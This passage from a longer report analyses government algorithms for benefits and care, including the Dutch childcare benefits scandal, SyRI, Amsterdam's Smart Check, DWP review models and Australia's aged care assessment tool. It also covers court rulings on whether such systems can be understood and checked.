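The largest debts came from how the office and the courts read the law. If a parent could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, they held that she was entitled to nothing for that year. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €20,000 and the state covers 90 per cent. The parent receives €18,000 and should add €2,000, but she pays only €1,500. Under the strict reading she owes the state the full €18,000. If the office had instead paid 90 per cent of the €19,500 that the nursery actually received, she would have been entitled to €17,550 and would owe €450. (These figures are invented.)

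Parents could appeal, but for years this did them little good. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the office to reduce the benefit in proportion. The wording of the law had not changed, and the court later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. Knowing exactly why she owed the money would not have helped a parent in 2015, because the judges shared the office's interpretation of the law.

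Another rule made repayment harder. It used no machine learning, and anyone in the office could understand it. According to Amnesty International, if officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the office assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes.

The model made the strict law more harmful by sending officials disproportionately to poor families, who had received the most and so had the most to repay. But it probably did not select most of the families who suffered. If officials checked 100 childcare applications a month from April 2013 to November 2019, they checked about 8,000 in total, some of them probably from the same families. That total is rough because the number of checks varied with the staff available, but it is far below the more than 43,000 people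 the government has since recognised as victims.

### Investigations of whole groups

The office also investigated childcare agencies and their customers together, because it believed that agencies often organised fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office for treating 232 families disproportionately harshly because they had used an agency it suspected.

Officials chose some of these groups by nationality. Amnesty International describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians that led the office to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. An official found these applicants with an ordinary database search, so she knew they were on her list because of their nationality, a discriminatory reason.

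The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had broken data protection law in three ways. It had kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator also found the last two discriminatory. Foreigners can claim the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the model used citizenship as an indicator, not lawful residence. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

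The regulator itself had trouble finding out how the office used nationality. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. The head of the benefits office corrected that statement only in April 2019. A parent who suspected discrimination in the meantime had little chance of proving it.

### The inquiries and the compensation

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had helped keep the strict practice going. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, concluded in 2024 that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, and warned that it could happen again.

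About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government finished its main assessment of their cases in February 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* reports that recognised victims received an average of €40,400, about 7,400 people were contesting their assessments, and the government had set aside €11.7 billion for the whole operation.

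Parents who lost a job or a home can ask for more compensation. By March 2026 about 19,000 had asked and 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government wants to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. In September the foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

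The state has also struggled to establish whom it harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that the errors delayed help for real victims. The ministry replied that it could not give a number without reassessing every file, and it does not plan to reclaim the money. If NRC is right, almost half of the recognised victims should not have qualified.

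The office continued to send large repayment demands after it stopped using the model. It halted its intensive checks in 2020 and began to restart them only in 2025, yet in 2024 it sent 576,000 large demands across all its benefits, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). Parents and tenants still receive money in advance based on their estimated income, and have to repay some of it if they earn more than estimated.

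### SyRI and the court that could not check it

A Dutch court struck down the legal basis for another risk-scoring system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), five months before the office abandoned its model. SyRI let municipalities and national agencies search for fraud involving benefits, taxes and employment law, and they used it in poor neighbourhoods. The law allowed them to link 17 categories of data, including data on people's work, taxes, property, housing, education, debts, pensions and benefits.

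A central body first replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of the people who matched and sent their data to an inspectorate of the social affairs ministry for further analysis. If the inspectorate still considered someone a risk, it filed a report, and nobody had to tell the person about it. The report could stay in a register for up to two years.

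Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state over SyRI. They suspected that it used deep learning to find patterns in people's data. The state replied that SyRI was much simpler and compared data using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. But the state would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, even to the court, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

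In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation was incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court considered fighting fraud an important aim, but any interference with private life must be necessary and proportionate. The judges could not assess this because they could not check which facts the model used, how the state had validated it, or whether it singled out poor people and migrants unfairly. They also did not see how someone could defend herself against a report without knowing how the system had produced it. The law provided too few other safeguards, such as an independent review before each project, to make up for this. The state did not appeal the ruling.

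The court ruled against SyRI because the state had to justify the interference and could not do so with a model that nobody outside could examine. It did not find that SyRI had made mistakes or was too complex to understand, and the state itself described the model as simple. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Eric Loomis had to show what was wrong with a secret score. The Hague court's approach protects people better, because most people in SyRI's files did not know they were there and so could not have challenged their own scores in court.

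### Amsterdam tries a model people can read

A model that shows its reasons might remedy the problem of hidden ones, and Amsterdam tried such a model, called Smart Check. It selected which applications for social assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort, to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that journalists tested with the city's help. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that calculates a separate contribution for each fact about an applicant and adds them up, so an engineer can plot how each fact affects the score. It used 15 facts, none of them gender or nationality, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator.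 According to the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, Smart Check also showed the caseworker which data had led to the result.

This openness could not fix the problems in the training data. Caseworkers had disagreed about what made an application worth investigating. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

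The city then checked whether the model treated groups equally, and the answer depends on how equality is measured. The figures below are for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
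| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same share of needless investigations.

An imperfect model usually cannot satisfy all of these measures at once if a larger share of one group's applications really does need investigating. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, with 60 applications that need investigating in the first and 40 in the second. Suppose a model catches three-quarters of these in each group and wrongly flags a quarter of the other applicants. In the first group it flags 45 people rightly and 10 wrongly, so 18 per cent of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 30 rightly and 15 wrongly,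 so 33 per cent are mistakes. Innocent people are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flag is more likely to be wrong in the second.

Amsterdam retrained the model after changing how much each past case counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had needed it. For applications that had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the two groups. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap was wider after the change.

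For about three months in 2023, the city used the new version on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose the cases. The city abandoned Smart Check that November.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56, which the city could easily have changed, was too low, but finds the reversal in bias harder to explain. Three months of applications may also have been too few to rule out chance. The caseworkers' own choices had not been neutral either, since they had wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

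The city found these faults by comparing the model's flags with investigators' conclusions for each group, and it could have done the same with an opaque model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run such a test on its own risk model. Reasons could still help an official check whether the fact behind a single flag was true. But she could not tell from them that the model was flagging too many women, because that pattern only becomes visible across hundreds of files.

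In 2021 the national benefits office also tried a new, simpler selection method on 500 housing benefit applications, using fixed warning signs such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the official knew which sign had led to the selection and told the applicant. A tenant who is told the reason knows which document to look for.

### Britain tests a model for Universal Credit reviews

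In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, separate from the model that checks requests for advances. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". Dutch officials also made the decisions on childcare benefit, so this assurance does little to rule out the same problems.

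DWP says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, and that its reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. It has good reason to look for mistakes. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a notice of a parliamentary report from February 2026, puts overpayments across all benefits at £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 per cent of spending.

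The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that claimants may not learn why the DWP selected them for review. It says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreigners, and that a model trained on past cases could repeat this. According to its research, only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so most of the claimants reviewed go through an intrusive check needlessly. In Denmark, Amnesty International found that 90 per cent of the cases opened by a model that used nationality did not involve fraud, according to Fortune (2024).

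The 21 per cent describes the existing reviews, so it does not show that the new model is bad. If 40 per cent of the claims the model selects contain errors, DWP could catch as many mistakes while reviewing about half as many people. DWP could publish that rate, with separate figures for disabled claimants and other groups, without helping anyone cheat.

DWP has a stronger case for hiding the criteria themselves, as with the advances model, because fraudsters might adapt to them. But the department could still show an independent auditor the full list and tell each claimant which part of her claim it wants to check. Telling claimants this would reveal a little about the model to people it has already selected, but would spare them from defending the whole claim.

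Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Amsterdam had set out in advance what it expected of Smart Check and let outsiders see the figures when the system fell short.

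## Australia's aged care algorithm: assessors who may not change the result

Australia's aged care assessors know far more about the people they deal with than the Dutch officials who handled childcare claims did, but they have less power over the result. Those officials could approve a claim whatever score had brought it to them. In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then sets the level of home care funding. Since 1 November 2025 the assessor has had to accept that level, even if she considers it clinically wrong.

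Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, meals and other help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes.

### From interview to budget

Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's summary *Aged care single assessment system*. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors without clinical qualifications can do home support assessments, and clinical assessors can do comprehensive ones. Assessors can record the answers online, in an app or on paper.

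The interview covers the person's physical, cognitive and social needs. If an answer suggests a problem, the assessor can add one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers have tested on patients. The version of the IAT the department trialled in 2023 included a mobility index, a depression scale, two incontinence scales and a cognitive test designed for Indigenous Australians.

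Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the classification algorithm uses the answers. It works out what the person can do for himself, then how well his existing help meets his needs. Next, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make his case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. If two men cannot shower alone but one has a daughter who helps him every morning, the algorithm would treat their abilities as the same and their unmet needs as different. Finally, it assigns each person one of eight Support at Home levels, refers him to a separate home support programme, or finds him ineligible for ongoing help.

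The budgets below come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) and are rounded to the nearest dollar. The last column shows how much a person loses each year if the algorithm places them one level too low.

| Level he should have | Annual budget from July 2026 | Annual loss if placed one level lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$11,010 | Depends on what other help he gets |
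| 2 | A$16,451 | A$5,441 |
| 3 | A$22,537 | A$6,085 |
| 4 | A$30,469 | A$7,932 |
| 5 | A$40,730 | A$10,261 |
| 6 | A$49,365 | A$8,636 |
| 7 | A$59,660 | A$10,295 |
| 8 | A$80,137 | A$20,477 |

Someone who needs level 2 but gets level 1 loses a third of their budget. Someone who needs level 8 but gets level 7 loses a quarter, which is more money than an entire level 2 package.

A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. For someone deteriorating that quickly, the priority category may matter more than the funding level. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their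 approved level of help at the end of June 2026, and more than 6,400 had died while waiting. Some people will die on any long waiting list for the very old, so these deaths do not show that the algorithm ranked people wrongly.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, insists that the assessments involve no artificial intelligence, and the department calls the algorithm rules-based. Both claims are mostly right, but in an email in the released papers, an official describes the compounding factors as "regression equations". The weights in such equations normally come from data, so this part of the algorithm is probably a simple learned model, like Idaho's care formula.

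*Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an expert critique published by Hindustan Times in April 2026, explains that the best way to build the algorithm would have been to record what care people received and whether they did well on it. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need. Experts disagree with one another, and an algorithm built this way can at best match what those experts would have awarded.

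### How assessors lost the override

The department ran a three-month trial of the IAT from April 2023, collected 22,002 assessments, and hired the actuaries Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system. According to Taylor Fry's review, the department had not yet decided how far a human should keep the final say over funding, and planned to test its models to help it decide.

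Taylor Fry examined the data but not the models. It advised that it would be prudent to run a system intended to set funding for a period before using it for that purpose. It also said that examining whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope". The trial data also had gaps. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They also seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The lack of cognitive testing is more worrying because many people who need home care have dementia, and a model can learn little about memory problems from assessments that didn't test for them.

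The department tested the questions on thousands of people and later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. But officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the current version had not been trialled live before it began to determine people's care, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. Aged Care Guide, a trade publication, also reports this evidence and adds that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override.

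The department prepared an email to assessors for 31 October 2025, the day before a new Aged Care Act was to take effect, announcing a revised manual. The email told assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home support classification, for example from level 3 to level 4. Officials also planned to telephone every assessment organisation. Their script, which is in the released papers, said that if the IAT produced a level 5, "the assessor will accept" it. Assessors could not make an exception for Indigenous people either, although they could choose culturally appropriate instruments during the interview.

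The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it had to type in a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with her employer as part of managing the contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational" about this, but an assessor would still need some courage to use the button, because the department was her employer's biggest customer.

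An assessor could still override the IAT to recommend a nursing home or certain short-term help. Restorative care provides about A$6,000 over up to 16 weeks to help someone regain abilities, and the end-of-life pathway provides about A$25,000 to people with three months or less to live. Although the programme aims to keep people at home, an assessor who thinks a man needs more than level 3 to live there safely may recommend a nursing home for him but not level 4.

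### Whether the law really removed the override

According to the script, the legal basis was section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets out the criteria for each level. The department read these criteria as allowing only the level the algorithm produced. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected to this reading. As Scarr (2026) told the Senate in March in *Senate Speech*, the ban on overriding appeared in a user guide, and section 81-10 did not mention overriding. Nobody had suggested to his committee that assessors would lose this power.

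The department probably has the better argument on the narrow legal point. If the Rules prescribe exactly one level for a given set of answers, no other level is lawful, and the Rules don't need a separate ban on overrides. But Scarr has identified how a legislature can remove officials' discretion without noticing. The committee saw a list of criteria and would have had to infer that an assessor could never depart from them.

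The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law* explains that, under the Act, the head of the department (the System Governor) is responsible for automated decisions and can override one that "isn't correct". This power would help if the software misread an answer or applied the wrong weight. It is much less clear that it would help someone whose level follows from the Rules but is too low for their needs, because that level is legally correct.

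Rae has denied that computers alone determine support levels. Assessors use judgement in deciding how to record what they see, and their answers can change the result. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* makes a similar point against comparisons with Robodebt, which sent debt notices without anyone looking at the individual case. But once an assessor has entered her answers, she cannot override the level they produce. If she believes the level is wrong but her answers are accurate, she can only accept it or change an answer she believes to be true. The rule puts honest assessors in a bad position, and any who change their answers will also spoil the data the department needs to improve the algorithm.

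### What the reviews show

An older person who disagrees with the classification has 28 days to ask the department in writing for a review. An assessor's organisation can ask for a correction within 42 days if it finds an error in the assessment. People often do not know the reasoning behind their level, as the critique in the Hindustan Times points out, so they may have little to put in a review request except that they need more help.

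More than 1,000 people had nevertheless asked for a review by July 2026, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Aged Care Guide reports how 541 requests had ended by the middle of the year. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Well over half of the requests ended without anyone deciding whether the original result was right.

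Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they considered on the merits, or 59 per cent. This high rate suggests that a person with grounds for complaint should ask for a review. It is not the tool's error rate, because people with good grounds were the most likely to ask, as in Idaho. If assessors kept up the pace of 2024–25, they would have completed about 130,000 assessments in the new system's first eight months, and the 132 changed decisions would be about one in a thousand. As an error rate, that is probably much too low, because many people with a wrong result will have been too ill, tired or poorly informed to challenge it.

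A changed decision does not always mean that the algorithm was at fault. The assessor may have recorded something wrongly, or the applicant may have sent in a medical report that the assessor never saw. If the Rules bind reviewers as they bind assessors, reviewers can correct wrong answers in an assessment, but they cannot correct a formula that gives too little weight to dementia, however well they do their work.

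Complaints also suggest that the IAT gives people too little. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see their clients regularly and may well recognise a bad assessment, but they also earn more when a client has a larger budget. The examples justify testing the algorithm, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it goes wrong.

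### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. His report on the IAT, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his conclusion that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. He agreed with the department's reading of the law but thought the law should change.

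Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box" because public information did not adequately explain how answers became results. A year earlier, in the released email about the regression equations, a department official had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the official meant that an expert who had the equations could follow them, while Anderson was describing what people could learn without them. As in Idaho, the obstacle was non-disclosure rather than complexity. The Rules set out the parts of the algorithm that deal with a person's abilities and unmet needs, but not the equations for compounding factors.

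The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. EconoTimes reports that Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent specialists calculate people's levels. This is a good test of openness, because an expert who can calculate a claimant's level can also find which answer lowered it. The teachers' expert in Houston saw part of the code behind their ratings and still could not calculate them.

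Anderson also found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions, one of which called for an audit body. Such a body could have asked before November 2025 whether anyone had tested the final formula.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his finding that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. The department could read its code, and the email shows that at least one official understood the algorithm's structure quite well. But the department had not understood that writing the algorithm into binding rules would turn any fault in the formula into a legal requirement. This differs from most accounts of the cognitive gap, which are about code that officials cannot read.

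UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that Anderson also found the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The department had also cited trials and consultations in a way that gave the impression they covered the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation.

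The investigation did not test how often the algorithm's results were clinically wrong, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The department could run one fairly cheaply by having two experienced clinicians assess each person in a random sample without seeing the algorithm's result. Using two would show how much clinicians differ from each other. If the algorithm's result was lower than both clinicians' far more often than it was higher than both, the complaints about underassessment would be much harder to dismiss.

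### Consistency and limited money

The government has a serious argument for a fixed result, which is that people with similar needs should get similar funding, whoever assesses them. An assessor who sees a frail man in a cold kitchen will want to give him more. If assessors could change the result, a generous assessor's clients would get more than a strict one's. The department also points out that funding is limited. Moving one person from level 7 to level 8 costs more than a full level 2 package for someone still in the queue, and an assessor may not think of people in the queue because they never meet them.

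But the algorithm guarantees consistency only after the assessor has filled in the form. Two assessors may record the same man differently, particularly if one lacks clinical training, and the override ban doesn't prevent this. A formula can also be consistently wrong, for example by underrating everyone with a certain neurological disease and so giving them all too little support.

The argument from scarcity is weaker than it looks, at least for the last financial year. Head Topics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from a small centrist party, told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion. Rae attributes the underspending to providers, who had expanded more slowly than the government expected. If he is right, slow provider growth, rather than a lack of money, would have kept higher classifications from producing much more care straight away.

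The department could have limited assessors' generosity without banning overrides. It could have required written reasons, which the software already had prompts for, and compared override rates between assessors. The overrides would also have shown where the algorithm was failing. If hundreds of assessors had independently raised the level of people with motor neurone disease, the department would have had good reason to examine how the formula treated the disease. The department gave up this information by telling assessors to accept every level, just when it began to use an untried formula.

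### An override or a referral

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a non-government bill to restore the override, co-sponsored by the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors depart from the IAT's result if they believe it underestimates a person's needs or priority. HelloCare (2026) reports that notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and that anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment.

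The bill deals only with results that are too low. This protects the people most at risk, but it would tend to raise spending and would leave any overly generous results in place. The governing Labor party voted against the bill and controls the lower house, which would also have to pass it.

Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that, on the day of the vote, Rae promised the government would create its own mechanism for assessors to refer complex cases to the department. The government expects to open this route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. A central team could treat similar cases alike, which answers the worry about generous assessors. It would also be slower, and the people most likely to need it include those who are deteriorating fast. The department's definition of "exceptional" matters because, if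 the algorithm underrates a common condition, the cases it gets wrong will be ordinary ones and may not qualify.

Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. He recommended legislation to let the officials who approve assessments replace a result with their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. In an interim report with 19 recommendations, a Senate committee also recommended changing the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

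### Disability budgets and a general law

Healthed reports that Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, plans to use computer-guided tools to generate budgets after an assessment of each participant's needs. Healthed describes this as a closer parallel to the IAT than Robodebt was, because the tools convert a person's disability into numbers and nobody has published the weights.

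The government is also planning a general law on automated decisions, which the Robodebt commission had asked it to consider. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on possible safeguards between November 2024 and January 2025. A general duty to explain automated decisions would help people challenge an IAT result. It would not let an assessor change the result while the aged care rules prescribe it, unless Parliament made the general law override such rules.

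## What courts have required people to be able to understand

Courts have differed on who must be able to understand a public system: any voter in Germany, the authority that uses the software in France and England, and experts acting for the public in Spain. Australia's Ombudsman asked only whether independent specialists could calculate an older person's funding level from what the government had published, not whether the older person could.

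### Voting computers that no voter could check

In Germany's parliamentary election of September 2005, about two million people in five states voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel that looked like the ballot paper, and a small display showed their choices. The machine stored the votes only on a removable memory module. When the polls closed, it added up the votes and printed the totals.

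Towns bought the machines to count faster, save money and keep people from casting invalid votes by accident. Two voters complained to parliament, which rejected their objections, and then to the Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that the public could not tell what the software did with a vote. The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports and Nedap's technical documents because they contained company secrets.

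The voters won on the main point in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The court relied on the principle that elections are public, which it derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Parliament gets its authority from the election, so citizens must be able to see for themselves that the count was honest. The court therefore held that they must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

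The Nedap machines failed this test. Polling station staff could check that the number of votes a machine reported matched the number of people who had voted, but not whether the machine had moved votes from one party to another. A recount would not have helped, because it would have used the data in the same memory module. The court also worried that one fault or one act of tampering could affect every machine that ran the program.

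Publishing the source code, the instructions that programmers write, would not have been enough, because only specialists could assess it, and they would do so long before election day. Official testing and seals could not replace citizens' own checks either.

A voting machine could meet the court's standard if it also printed each vote on paper, let the voter check the paper before casting the vote, and kept the paper for a recount. Voters would not need to understand computers, because anyone who can read and count could check the electronic total against the paper votes.

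The court accepted that public scrutiny can sometimes be limited to serve another constitutional aim. Postal voting, for example, is harder to observe but lets more people take part. The court found no comparable reason for the voting computers. They could still prevent miscounts if they also produced a paper record, and Germany already got preliminary results from paper ballots within hours.

The court still let the 2005 result stand. Nobody had evidence that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and the court thought their possible effect on the make-up of parliament was marginal at most. It gave more weight to preserving an elected parliament than to correcting the error, and noted that the authorities had broken the constitution unintentionally, when the law was still unclear. The outcome is slightly awkward, since the machines were unlawful because they made such evidence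 hard to find. But repeating the election in the affected constituencies more than three years later would have been a drastic remedy for a fault that may not have affected the result.

The ruling struck down the regulations on voting machines but not the statute that permits them, so Germany could still use machines that produce a checkable record. According to *Voting machines* by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal election authority, 2005 was the last parliamentary election in which voting machines could be used.

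### Whether the voter's test could apply to benefits

Part of the judgment would support a wider rule. The Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that the rule of law requires the state to exercise power publicly, so that citizens can see what its bodies do and hold them to account. This reasoning would also cover a benefits office, since it too exercises state power.

However, most of the reasoning is specific to elections. Every public body in a democracy gets its authority, directly or indirectly, from the vote. And because the ballot is secret, a voter cannot later check how the machine recorded her choice and have it corrected. A benefit claimant, by contrast, has a file in her name, a decision letter and usually a right of appeal.

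Counting votes is also a simpler task than applying benefit law, and people did it without computers. Benefit law was too complicated for most claimants to understand long before anyone automated it, so many decisions that officials make by hand would fail a rule that every citizen must be able to check a decision without expert help.

A narrower version seems workable, in which a benefits office sends each claimant the facts it used and each step of its calculation. Claimants could then check the result without examining the program that produced it, as paper ballots allow voters to do. With that information, people could have caught Robodebt's averaging or checked an Idaho care budget themselves.

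This works less well for predictions. A claimant can add up her fortnightly earnings again, but she has no similar figures to check when a model estimates a 7 per cent chance that her claim contains fraud. The estimate may be poor even if the calculation is correct, and she would need the outcomes of many other people's cases to find out whether it is.

### France and algorithms that change their own rules

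France's Constitutional Council put the burden of understanding on the public authority. In 2018 a group of senators asked it to review a law that let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They objected that some algorithms revise their own rules as they process data, so an authority might not know which rule it had applied to a particular person.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law only because of the conditions attached to it. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, explain the main features of how it did so. It may not rely on the algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. If the person asks the authority to reconsider, it may not base its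 answer solely on the algorithm, so it cannot just run the same check again.

The authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can follow, how the algorithm handled her case. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules may not be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. For example, a model that retrains itself every night might refuse an applicant on Tuesday whom it would have accepted on Monday, without any official having decided to change anything. Under the French ruling, somebody has to approve the new version before it decides cases.

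This does not ban learned models. A model that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, and a short regression formula could probably meet the other conditions. Those conditions would be harder to meet with a large neural network, because an authority that cannot understand the model can hardly explain it to a claimant.

The word "sole" weakens these limits because it confines them to purely algorithmic decisions. They do not apply if an official formally makes the decision, even if she almost always accepts the algorithm's result. An authority could therefore avoid them by adding an official who has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

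### What police must know about software they buy

An authority may be unable to explain a program because a company owns it. The Court of Appeal in England dealt with this problem in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near police cameras in Cardiff that scanned the faces of passers-by. Software from the Japanese company NEC compared each face with a list of people the police were looking for. If it found a likely match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person.

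Bridges won on several grounds. One was that the rules gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Another was that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to properly consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes.

The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. NEC said that it had trained the program on a balanced set of faces but would not release the details because they were commercially confidential. The court understood NEC's position, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves about bias, either directly or through independent verification, and could not delegate that duty.

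According to the force's figures, the software produced 290 alerts over about a year, and 208 of them were wrong. Among alerts for women 82 per cent were wrong, compared with 66 per cent for men. This difference doesn't establish that the program was biased. The police deleted the data of everyone the software did not match, so nobody could say how many men and women had walked past the cameras or what share of each group it had wrongly flagged.

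The police also pointed out that an officer checked each match. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people make mistakes recognising faces too.

*Bridges* requires a different kind of understanding from the French decision. A police force could meet the equality duty without knowing how the program compares two faces, provided it had good evidence of how often the program errs and with whom. Amsterdam obtained such evidence when it tested Smart Check on different groups. A French authority that relies on an algorithm alone has to explain how it treated an individual, which error rates cannot do. The English approach seems adequate for a camera that only suggests whom an officer should look at, but a claimant who is refused a benefit needs the individual explanation that the French approach requires.

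### Italian teachers and a rule that judges can read

In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, considered an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The education ministry had used it to fill a large number of permanent posts across the country, created by a 2015 reform. Without explanation, some teachers were placed hundreds of kilometres from home, or at a level of schooling they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts that those teachers would have preferred.

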